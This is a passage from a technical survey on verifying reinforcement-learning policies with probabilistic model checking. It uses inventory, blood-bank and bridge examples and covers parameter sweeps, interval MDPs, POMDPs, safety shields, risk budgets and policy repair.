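| Day | Mean demand (units) | Chance of more than 20 units |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, Friday | 6.5 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Tuesday, Thursday | 5 | 8.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
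| Wednesday | 8 | 9.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Saturday | 1.75 | 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Sunday | 3.25 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹¹ |

Over 100 days, the chance of at least one such day is about 0.15%. This is almost five million times the smallest probability in the study, 3.14 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is the lowest possible chance of an empty store.

However, that figure is not wrong by a factor of five million. The label *empty* mainly covers stockouts after a weekend, so Sunday's tail matters most, and over 14 Sundays it adds up to 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Demand in that tail would not always empty a well-stocked store, but the probability the model omits is larger than the result itself. The result shows that a stockout is extremely unlikely in the model, but its exact value means little.

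The cut matters more for unmet demand. If the bank opened every Wednesday with 20 units, a Wednesday shortage would be impossible in the model, but the full Poisson distribution gives a 0.13% chance that one occurs within 14 weeks.

The shape of the distribution matters far more than its tail. If hospitals request pools one at a time and independently, Wednesday demand has a mean of 32 pools and a standard deviation of 5.7. Gross instead draws the number of four-pool units from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 8, which gives the same mean demand but a standard deviation of 11.3 pools. With 12 units (48 pools) in stock, the chance of a Wednesday shortage is 6.4% in his model and 0.3% with single requests. Doctors may request several pools at once, so real demand could be closer to either model, and Gross's could greatly overstate the risk of a shortage.

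### Changing the numbers and checking again

The simplest remedy is a parameter sweep. The developer changes a number in the model, rebuilds the policy's chain and recomputes the probability, without retraining the network. Rebuilding is necessary because the policy may now reach new states.

Gross suggests sweeps to prepare a blood bank for seasonal changes or a pandemic. His PRISM program calculates all demand probabilities from seven daily rates, so the developer only has to change those rates. A 10% rise in Wednesday demand raises the chance of a shortage with 12 units in stock from 6.4% to 11%.

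In the bridge study, Gross varied the budget cap. The chance of ever emptying the budget was 2.0 in a million with a cap of 9, 1.2 in a million with 10 and 0.5 in a million with 11. He made up most of the wear rates, so varying those would have been more informative.

The model's probabilities need to be varied together, not just one at a time. The table shows the chance that the three-state shop, starting with high stock, runs out within three days. Here a is the chance of moving from high to low, b is the chance of moving from low to empty, and the chance of staying low is fixed at 0.2.

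| | b = 0.05 | b = 0.10 | b = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.05 | 0.5% | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| a = 0.10 | 1.1% | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| a = 0.15 | 1.5% | 3.1% | 4.6% |

The policy's risk exceeds a 4% limit when a and b are both 0.15. Varying them one at a time would not reveal this, because changing only one from its original value of 0.10 never raises the risk above 3.2%.

Checking a full grid quickly becomes too slow. Five values for each of the seven daily rates make 78,125 combinations. At 50 seconds per check, about what the bridge failure probability took, the sweep would run for 45 days. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes parametric models as an alternative. These contain unknowns instead of numbers, and tools such as Storm can analyse a whole range of values together. For the shop, the result is the formula ab(2.2 − a), which produces every entry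 in the table.

A parameter sweep adds no conservatism, because each result applies to one specific model. But it does not guarantee anything for values between or beyond the tested ones, or show how likely any value is.

### Intervals instead of single probabilities

The interval MDPs of the previous section, which give each transition a range of probabilities, can also express uncertainty about demand or wear. For a fixed policy, the highest probability of an unwanted event follows from the usual recursion with one change:

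$$x_k(s) = \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,x_{k-1}(s')$$

Here 𝒫(s) contains every distribution over the next states whose probabilities lie within the bounds. Suilen and colleagues explain how to find the worst one without trying them all. Suppose every uncertain probability in the three-state shop may be off by up to 0.05. From low stock, the bounds are then 0.65–0.75 for high, 0.15–0.25 for low and 0.05–0.15 for empty.

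1. Sort the next states from most to least dangerous, using the values from the previous pass: empty, low, high.
2. Give each state its lower bound. These add up to 0.85, so 0.15 remains.
3. Distribute the remainder in order, up to each upper bound. Empty receives 0.10 and reaches 0.15. Low receives the last 0.05 and reaches 0.20. High stays at 0.65.

With these probabilities, the three-day risk from high stock is 4.6%. Sorting the states in the opposite order gives the lowest risk, 0.5%. These two calculations give both extremes of the sweep and cover all the values in between. PRISM and Storm support this method.

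The intervals give a wide range of probabilities, and over longer horizons the range can become too wide to be useful. The shop's chance of running out within 100 days is 67% with the original numbers and between 25% and 91% with the intervals. A policy can fail a requirement in the worst case even though its true risk is acceptable.

### Learning the intervals from records

The bounds can come from logged data. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use such bounds to decide which actions a policy may take. They count how often each state-action pair occurred and what followed, then divide the permitted chance of error δ equally among all the transitions. Hoeffding's inequality gives the margin around each estimate, as it did for simulated runs in the previous section, but with the number of visits to the state-action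 pair in place of the number of runs. With confidence at least 1 − δ, all the true probabilities lie within their intervals, and any bound the checker derives from those intervals holds.

The three-state shop has five uncertain transition probabilities. Allowing each interval a 1% chance of missing the true value gives 95% confidence in all five together. For a margin of 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality then requires 1,060 visits to high stock and 1,060 to low stock. If the shop always restocks fully after running out, stock is low on about one trading day in nine, so the records would have to cover 26 years. Clopper-Pearson intervals need only about a third as many visits for the probabilities near 10%. Galesloot and colleagues chose Hoeffding's inequality for its simplicity and acknowledge that tighter methods exist.

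Larger models need far more data. The platelet policy's chain has 41,987 transitions. At 90% confidence, the level Galesloot and colleagues used, 1,000 visits to every state would still leave a margin of eight percentage points, which is larger than most of the demand probabilities.

A blood bank can reduce this problem because demand does not depend on stock. The bank can use all 520 Wednesdays in ten years of records to estimate one Wednesday distribution, instead of a separate one for each of several hundred stock situations. The margin is still about nine percentage points for the probability of each possible demand. If the bank assumes a Poisson distribution, it only has to estimate the mean, which the records put at 8 ± 0.24 units. The chance of a Wednesday shortage with 12 units is then between 5.3% and 7.6%. This narrow range depends entirely on the Poisson assumption, and the comparison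 with single requests showed that this assumption can change the same probability by a factor of 20.

A policy can also be too conservative to be useful. When Galesloot and colleagues trained policies for Frozen Lake on small datasets, the policies that had to be safe in the worst case avoided the holes but never reached the goal. With more data, they did as well as policies without this restriction.

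Verification may need an extra assumption about transitions that never occur in the data. Suppose the records leave a range of 0 to 0.3 for the daily chance of recovering from a stockout. In the worst case, the chance is 0 and the stockout never ends. If the lower bound is 0.00000001 instead, the stockout is certain to end eventually. Whether a policy meets the requirement that every stockout eventually ends can therefore depend on whether recovery is possible at all, which Galesloot and colleagues assume the developer knows. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* handles intervals that include zero without this assumption, but it needs a special kind of automaton for general temporal formulas. Formulas with a step limit, such as F≤100 empty, need neither the assumption nor the special automaton.

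### Probabilities with a common cause

The worst-case calculation sets the probabilities in each state separately, so it can combine values that cannot both be true. Suppose a policy orders extra stock after a busy day, and the extra spoils if the next day is quiet. Each day is busy with the same unknown probability θ, between 0.3 and 0.7. The chance of a busy day followed by a quiet one is θ(1 − θ), which is at most 25%. The interval model allows a 70% chance of a busy day followed by a 70% chance of a quiet one, so the calculation gives 49%.

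Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, avoid some of this by finding the parameter values that fit all the intervals at once. Suppose the chance of a busy day is θ on Tuesdays and θ/2 on Saturdays, and the data give intervals of 0.20–0.28 for Tuesdays and 0.08–0.12 for Saturdays. The Saturday data imply that θ lies between 0.16 and 0.24, so only values from 0.20 to 0.24 fit both, which also narrows the Saturday interval to 0.10–0.12.

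If the Saturday interval were 0.15–0.22, no value of θ would fit both days. Schnitzer and colleagues treat this as statistical evidence that the model's structure is wrong. Separate intervals would not reveal the contradiction.

Finding the best policy when unknowns are shared across states is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on all such problems. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore use conservative approximations. They added the method to PRISM and tested it on models with up to 1.7 million states, where it gave substantially tighter results than ordinary intervals from the same data.

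### Drift and busy streaks

Suilen and colleagues explain that an interval model's worst-case bound still holds if demand drifts within the intervals, because the calculation may choose new probabilities at every step. But learned intervals describe the period in which the shop collected the data. If a new hospital wing opens next year, demand may fall outside them altogether, and a 95% confidence level does not account for this. More data from before the change would only narrow the intervals around the old value.

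Correlated demand can be harder to notice. Suppose one day in ten is busy and the shop runs out after three busy days in a row. If the days are independent, the probability that three given consecutive days are all busy is 0.001. If instead half of all busy days are followed by another, for example during a flu outbreak, while the overall share of busy days stays at 10%, the probability is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, or 25 times as high.

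A shop that assumes busy days are independent and counts 100 of them in 1,000 days gets an interval of about 0.08 to 0.12 for the probability of a busy day. Even the upper limit gives a probability of only 0.12³, or 0.0017, for three busy days in a row. To correct this, the modeller has to include in the state whether the previous day was busy and estimate a separate probability for each case.

Marzari and colleagues list such mismatches between model and reality among the field's open problems. Researchers also haven't settled whether a guarantee should apply to the policy alone, the policy in one environment, or a set of possible environments.

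### Wrong counts and hidden damage

Intervals on demand do not account for errors in the policy's input. Suppose the three-state shop's records wrongly show high stock on one low-stock day in ten, at random. On those days the policy waits instead of ordering, which raises the chance of running out the next day from 0.1 to 0.5. The three-day risk rises from 2.1% to 3.0%. To compute this, the modeller keeps the true stock and the recorded stock as separate variables and gives the policy only the recorded stock. Gross suggests a similar test for the platelet policy, with small errors in the stock figures.

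Inspection has the same problem. The bridge model assumes that every condition rating is correct, but Gross cites field studies in which trained inspectors rated the same component several points apart. On the ten-point scale, three points separate a good bridge from a poor one. Inspectors also struggle to detect corrosion below the surface.

A partially observable MDP (POMDP) represents this situation. It has the usual states and transitions, but the policy receives only an observation, such as a rating, that several states can share. A good policy may then need memory, because a bridge whose rating has dropped twice in three years is probably in worse condition than one with a stable rating.

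Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, point out that finding such a policy is much harder than checking one. No algorithm can decide in every case whether there is a policy that avoids the bad states forever with a probability above a given limit. But if a given policy has a finite number of memory states, a checker can pair each state of the model with each memory state to get an ordinary Markov chain. The checking time then grows polynomially with the size of the model and the memory.

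In the paper's example, a robot on a 12-cell grid detects only the colour of its cell, and each move succeeds with probability 0.9. A policy with four memory states tries to move right three times and then goes back and forth between two safe cells. The chain that combines the cells with the memory states has at most 48 states. The robot reaches the safe cells with probability 0.9³, or 0.729.

Model checking can therefore handle policies with memory, although COOL-MC is restricted to memoryless ones. A rule that remembers whether last week was busy needs only two memory states. Recurrent neural networks are much harder to check, because their memory is a list of real numbers and almost every history produces a different list. Marzari and colleagues warn that approximations of this memory can include values that no actual history produces, which leads to false alarms or overly cautious results.

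A POMDP also needs observation probabilities, such as how often an inspector rates a poor bridge as fair. Gross left observation errors out of the bridge model because data on them are rarely available. If the modeller guesses these probabilities, the verified probability depends on one more uncertain assumption.

### Faults that belong to the policy

Gross accepts that his guarantees apply only to the model, but argues that a small model is still useful for finding faults. Behaviour such as neglecting bridges near the end of the planning period comes from the network, so it may carry over to similar environments. On this view, developers could train a policy in a large simulator and use a small PRISM program to debug it.

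Some faults that a check finds are real even if the demand model is wrong. Suppose a check finds that the platelet policy orders nothing on a Friday with four units in stock. The network will make the same choice in a real blood bank whenever it receives the same inputs, whatever the demand. That choice is also a mistake under any plausible demand, because weekend demand averages five units and there is no delivery between Saturday's and Tuesday's.

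The inference holds only if the inputs occur in practice, the deployed software processes them and the network's choice in the same way as the checker, and the action is wrong for every plausible set of probabilities. The apparent bias toward bridge 1 does not meet the last condition, because it would be sensible if bridge 1 wore out faster. Late neglect might not meet the first condition, because an operator who always gives the network an early year as input would never trigger it.

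Gross's studies do not test whether faults carry over, because he trained and checked each policy on the same small model. A policy trained on real wear data would be a different network and might not have the same faults.

The argument also holds in only one direction. A policy that passes every check on the small model may still fail in the real system, in situations the model leaves out.

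## Correcting a policy that fails the check

A developer whose policy fails a requirement can restrict its actions with a shield, which blocks or replaces unsafe actions, or change the policy itself. Before trying either, it helps to compute the lowest probability of failure that any policy can achieve. The three-state shop has a 67.3% chance of running out within 100 days even though it orders at every opportunity, so no change to its policy can meet a 5% limit. It needs a larger store or a faster supplier. In the platelet model, a better policy could remove nearly all of the 2.9% risk.

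Either correction produces a new policy, so the developer has to rebuild the induced chain and check every requirement again, including those the old policy met. For example, a correction that reduces stockouts may cause more units to expire.

### A shield for a daily order

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, base their shields on the risk of each action. This is the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the policy takes action a now and the safest possible actions afterwards:

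$$risk(s,a) = \sum_{s'} Tr(s,a,s')\,P_{\min}(s')$$

Here P_min(s′) is the lowest probability that any policy can achieve from s′. The shield permits every action whose risk is at most a limit δ. If no action qualifies, it permits only those with the lowest risk.

In the perishable-stock example from the first section, the shelf holds three old units and four newer ones. The table shows how today's order affects the risk of a shortage tomorrow.

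| Order | Chance of unmet demand tomorrow | Permitted under a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | no |
| 1 | 61% | no |
| 2 | 55% | no |
| 3 or 4 | 30% | no |
| 5 or 6 | 14% | no |
| 7 or 8 | 4% | yes |
| 9 or more | 0% | yes |

The manager's order of five is too small. A shield could replace it with seven, the nearest permitted order. This is better than choosing the lowest-risk order, which might be 30 units, most of which would spoil. If the supplier can deliver at most six units, no order meets the limit, and the shield has to allow a 14% risk.

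A shield can act before or after the policy chooses an order. If it acts before, the policy selects only from the permitted orders, so the training algorithm must handle a changing list of actions. Replacing the order afterwards works with any algorithm, but Pranger and Könighofer warn that it can bias what the policy learns. If the developer removes the shield after training, as Gross presumably did in the sepsis study, its guarantee no longer applies.

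### Why a daily limit is not a limit over time

Small daily risks add up, as with the daily service limits in the second section. If the shield limits the chance of a stockout to 1% a day, the chance of at least one stockout over 100 days can be as high as 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%. A daily limit of about 0.05% would keep that chance below 5%, but would rule out every order below nine in the table. It would also prevent the policy from accepting a 2% risk on one expensive day and almost none on the others, even though doing so might cost less.

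A shield that looks further ahead can still approve a series of orders whose combined risk exceeds the limit. Suppose a small order carries a 4% chance of a stockout and a large one carries none. The risk formula assumes the safest actions afterwards, so a small order today has a 4% risk over the whole run, which is within a 5% limit. The same calculation permits a small order every day after that. A policy that always places small orders has a 98.3% probability of running out within 100 days, even though the shield approves every order. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this happens because a shield without memory does not count the risk a policy has already taken.

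### A risk budget for the whole run

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add the remaining risk to the state. A run starts with a budget q equal to the overall limit. At each step, the policy chooses an action and also a budget q(s′) for every possible next state. The shield requires that

$$\sum_{s'} Tr(s,a,s')\,q(s') \le q \qquad\text{and}\qquad q(s') \ge P_{\min}(s')$$

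so the average budget never rises, and every state receives enough for the safest policy to continue. An unsafe state always has a budget of 1.

In the example, the shop starts with a risk budget of 0.05. A small order leads to a stockout with probability 0.04, which leaves 0.01 to divide among the other outcomes. If no stockout occurs, the new budget is 0.01/0.96, or about 0.0104. A second small order would need 0.04, so the shield no longer permits the policy to place one with certainty, but it does permit a small order with probability 0.26 and a large one otherwise. If the policy uses its whole budget, the total risk is 0.04 + 0.96 × (0.01/0.96), which is exactly 0.05.

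The budget works like a certificate that never rises on average, so the chance of reaching an unsafe state cannot exceed the starting budget. This limit holds for any policy that satisfies the two conditions, even an untrained one, so it also applies during training.

The guarantee assumes a finite model and known probabilities for everything that affects safety. The computed P_min must also not be lower than the true value, which rules out ordinary value iteration, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use interval iteration. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) presents a later method that works with ranges of probabilities instead of known values.

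The 2025 method also has no time limit. In a shop that is certain to run out of stock eventually, P_min is 1 in every state and no policy qualifies. The modeller would have to add the day to the state and end the run after day 100, which makes the model about a hundred times larger.

### When the shield sees only one run

Some policies give the shield risk budgets, which specify how the policy divides the risk, but most give it only a proposed action. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a policy provides only an action, no shield can always guarantee a risk limit between 0 and 1 and also leave every safe policy unchanged.

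In their counterexample, tomorrow is equally likely to be busy or quiet. On either kind of day, the policy can choose an action that is certain to cause a stockout or one that is certain to prevent it. The probability of a stockout may not exceed 50%, so a policy may cause one on busy days or on quiet days, but not on both. If the day is busy and the policy proposes the action that causes a stockout, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done on a quiet day. Blocking the action may interfere with a safe policy, but permitting it on both kinds of day breaks the limit.

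Heck and colleagues build shields that guarantee that risk stays within a set limit but may block some safe policies. They start with a shield that permits only the safest actions and go through a log of past decisions. For each decision, they check how risky the worst policy could be if the shield also permitted that action after that exact history. If the risk stays within the limit, they add the action. The order matters because actions added early use up some of the allowed risk, which may leave too little for more useful actions later.

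The tests used four small models, the largest with about 87,000 states. The table shows results for policies trained without regard to safety. For each shield, it gives the chance of reaching a bad state and the share of the policy's actions that the shield permits.

| Task and limit | No shield | Only safest actions | Limit on each action | Built from logged histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, 5% | 47.9% | 0%; 77% | 47.9%; 100% | 5.0%; 85% |
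| Drone delivery, 20% | 24.0% | 0%; 21% | 24.0%; 100% | 20.0%; 66% |
| Drone delivery, larger model, 5% | 91.2% | 0%; 16% | 0%; 16% | 5.0%; 26% |

In the first two tasks, the shield that limits each action separately never intervenes, and the policy exceeds the permitted risk. In the third, the same type of shield is as strict as the one that permits only the safest actions. The history-based shield uses nearly all the permitted risk in all three tasks. Heck and colleagues do not report how much reward the policies lost, and a shield that permits more actions does not necessarily permit those with high reward.

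### How much reward a shield costs

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues did measure reward when they tested the 2025 method. They trained PPO with the risk budget on six tasks, including grid worlds and a version of Pacman, with risk limits from 0.1% to 5%. The policies stayed within the limit throughout training, and in the four grid worlds they reached the maximum reward or came very close. Training usually took slightly longer, and much longer in two tasks where the direct route to the goal crosses lava and the policy has to find a detour.

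A grid world with a safe detour is a favourable case. In inventory ordering, reducing the risk of a stockout usually means holding more stock and wasting more of it, so some loss is likely even after perfect training.

A shield can also slow down each decision, though the delay hardly matters for an inventory policy that places one order a day. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) tested five navigation policies that had no collisions in 100 trials. A check of the networks still found inputs for which each policy would steer into a wall. A shield eliminated the collisions while changing at most 11% of the actions, but it made the system 31 to 40 times slower. They therefore proposed running the shield only in regions where they could not prove the network safe.

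### Training under a constraint

The usual alternative to a shield is to train the policy under a limit on expected violations. Lagrangian methods turn the limit into a penalty whose weight rises while measured violations exceed the limit. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) instead keeps each update small enough that its estimate of the new policy's violations stays reasonably accurate.

Discounting weakens the guarantee provided by a limit on expected stockouts, even if a policy meets the limit exactly. Without discounting, a limit of 0.05 on the expected number of days without stock over 100 days also keeps the chance of any stockout at or below 5%. With a discount factor of 0.99, a stockout on day 100 counts as only 0.366 of a day, so the same limit guarantees only that the chance is at most 0.05/0.366, or 13.7%.

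Training may also fail to keep the policy within the limit. In *ProSh*, Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) point out that Lagrangian methods don't guarantee safety during training or for the final policy, and that CPO's bounds hold only close to the current policy. In the experiments with the risk budget, both methods appeared to learn the constraint, but neither achieved a good reward on every task. A developer who uses them should check the resulting policy like any other trained policy.

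*ProSh* combines a risk budget with a network that estimates future costs, so it needs no model of the environment. Its bound on the expected cost depends on how accurate those estimates are. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method that learns to estimate whether a whole sequence of actions will end safely. The resulting policies were considerably safer during training on navigation tasks, but the learned estimate does not prove that they are safe.

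### Repair with feedback from the model checker

Instead of restricting the policy, a developer can use the result of the check to change it. In the November 2026 study whose taxi networks appeared in earlier sections, Gross had language models write and revise the weights of small networks directly. This is possible because a few neurons can express an exact rule. If x is a whole number, such as the fuel level, two neurons can test whether it is at least c:

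$$\max(x-c+1,\,0) - \max(x-c,\,0) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \ge c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The procedure has three steps:

1. The language model receives the PRISM program, the formula and the shape of the network. It writes all the weights and lists 5 to 20 states with the action it intends in each, which lets the software catch arithmetic mistakes.
2. Storm computes the optimal actions in each state. The language model receives a list of states where the network chooses differently and revises the weights, up to five times.
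3. COOL-MC computes the probability that the policy satisfies the formula. If it is too low, the language model receives this probability, a sample of the network's decisions and one simulated run, and revises the weights again. It has to work out for itself which decisions cause the violation.

Gross ran this 18 times, three times for each combination of two language models and three tasks. In every run, the first network achieved the best possible probability. The runs therefore show that language models can write good small policies, but not whether feedback helps.

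Six further runs used the fuel requirement, under which the taxi must complete two jobs without ever carrying a passenger on less than four units of fuel. In five runs, the first network already met the requirement with probability 1. In the other run, the first network met it with probability 0, and revising the network to match the optimal actions raised the probability to 1.

In one of the five successful cases, the same kind of revision had the opposite effect. In that run, described in the third section, the share of states with an optimal action rose from 37.9% to 98.4% while the probability of meeting the requirement fell from 1 to 0. One round of feedback from the checker brought the probability back to 1.

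This run shows that an aggregate score can improve while safety fails. The score compared the network's choices with the actions Storm had computed as optimal for this requirement, but it counted every state equally, including those the taxi never visits. The model has up to 6,880 states, so the remaining 1.6% could be as many as 110 wrong decisions. The first network chose wrongly in 62% of the states, but none of those errors affected safety.

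The run is weaker evidence that language models can repair unsafe policies. It is the only one of the 24 runs in which feedback from the checker changed the outcome, and keeping the first network would also have worked. The procedure gave no basis for keeping that network, because it does not compute the probability until after step 2. Checking after every revision would have avoided the problem.

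### Further training on the failures

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) uses failed checks to guide further training. Its policies are decision trees, which choose an action by comparing inputs with thresholds. The verifier follows regions of states through time, much as MOSAIC does. When a region violates the requirement, the verifier traces the run back to an earlier point, and half of the new training episodes start there. The verifier then checks the new policy, which replaces the old one only if it passes a comparison based on the proofs rather than the reward.

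To find out how much the failures themselves contribute, König and colleagues also ran the same loop with ordinary starting states.

| Measure | Before | Trained from failures | Ordinary starting states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart: steps proved safe, average | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| Pole on a cart: average reward | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| Car in a valley: runs with a complete proof | 0 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
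| Car in a valley: average reward | 84 | 92 | 92 |

For the car, a complete proof means that it reaches the top of the hill within 200 steps from every starting position. Most of the improvement also occurs without the failures, so much of it comes from repeated training and checking. The verifier did not prove any pole policy safe for all 200 steps, mainly because it ran out of memory.

The pole policies also became safer while their average reward fell. Even before the repair, a high reward did not guarantee safety. One policy with a nearly perfect average reward failed from 12 of 100 million random starting positions, so a test of 1,000 runs would almost certainly miss the failures.

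The method assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. When demand is random, a developer could instead start training from states on the most probable runs that end in a stockout, and recompute the probability after each round.

### Is there a test on inventory?

The demonstrations above use games, simulated robots and other small benchmarks. One task in the risk-budget study resembles inventory ordering. The policy fills a buffer that holds up to 20 data packets, and it can do so quickly or slowly. At each step, one packet leaves with probability 0.7. The safety requirement limits how often the policy may use the fast option, while an empty buffer only lowers the reward. A shop with similar rules would have a strict limit on express deliveries but only a penalty for running out of stock.

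*Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (Stappert, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) includes an inventory problem with random demand and delivery times. The policy can choose only actions close to those of a simple rule. If the rule suggests ordering five units and the permitted difference is two, the policy can order between three and seven. Across the paper's three problems, such restrictions could improve training considerably, but overly strict ones could lead to worse policies. The restriction doesn't limit the probability of a stockout, so a developer would still have to compute that probability.

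The platelet model is small enough for a shield with a risk budget, because storing the lowest achievable risk for all 1,684,220 states at each of the 200 steps takes about 2.7 gigabytes. The shield should use the label *unmet* instead of *empty*.

However, a 5% limit on unmet demand may be impossible to meet. On Friday, stock and order together cannot exceed 30 units, which must last until Tuesday morning. Demand over the four days averages 18 units and exceeds 30 with probability 0.33%. Any policy therefore has a 4.6% chance of a shortage over 14 weekends, before counting expired units or shortages on other days. Raising the model's storage limit might help more than any shield.
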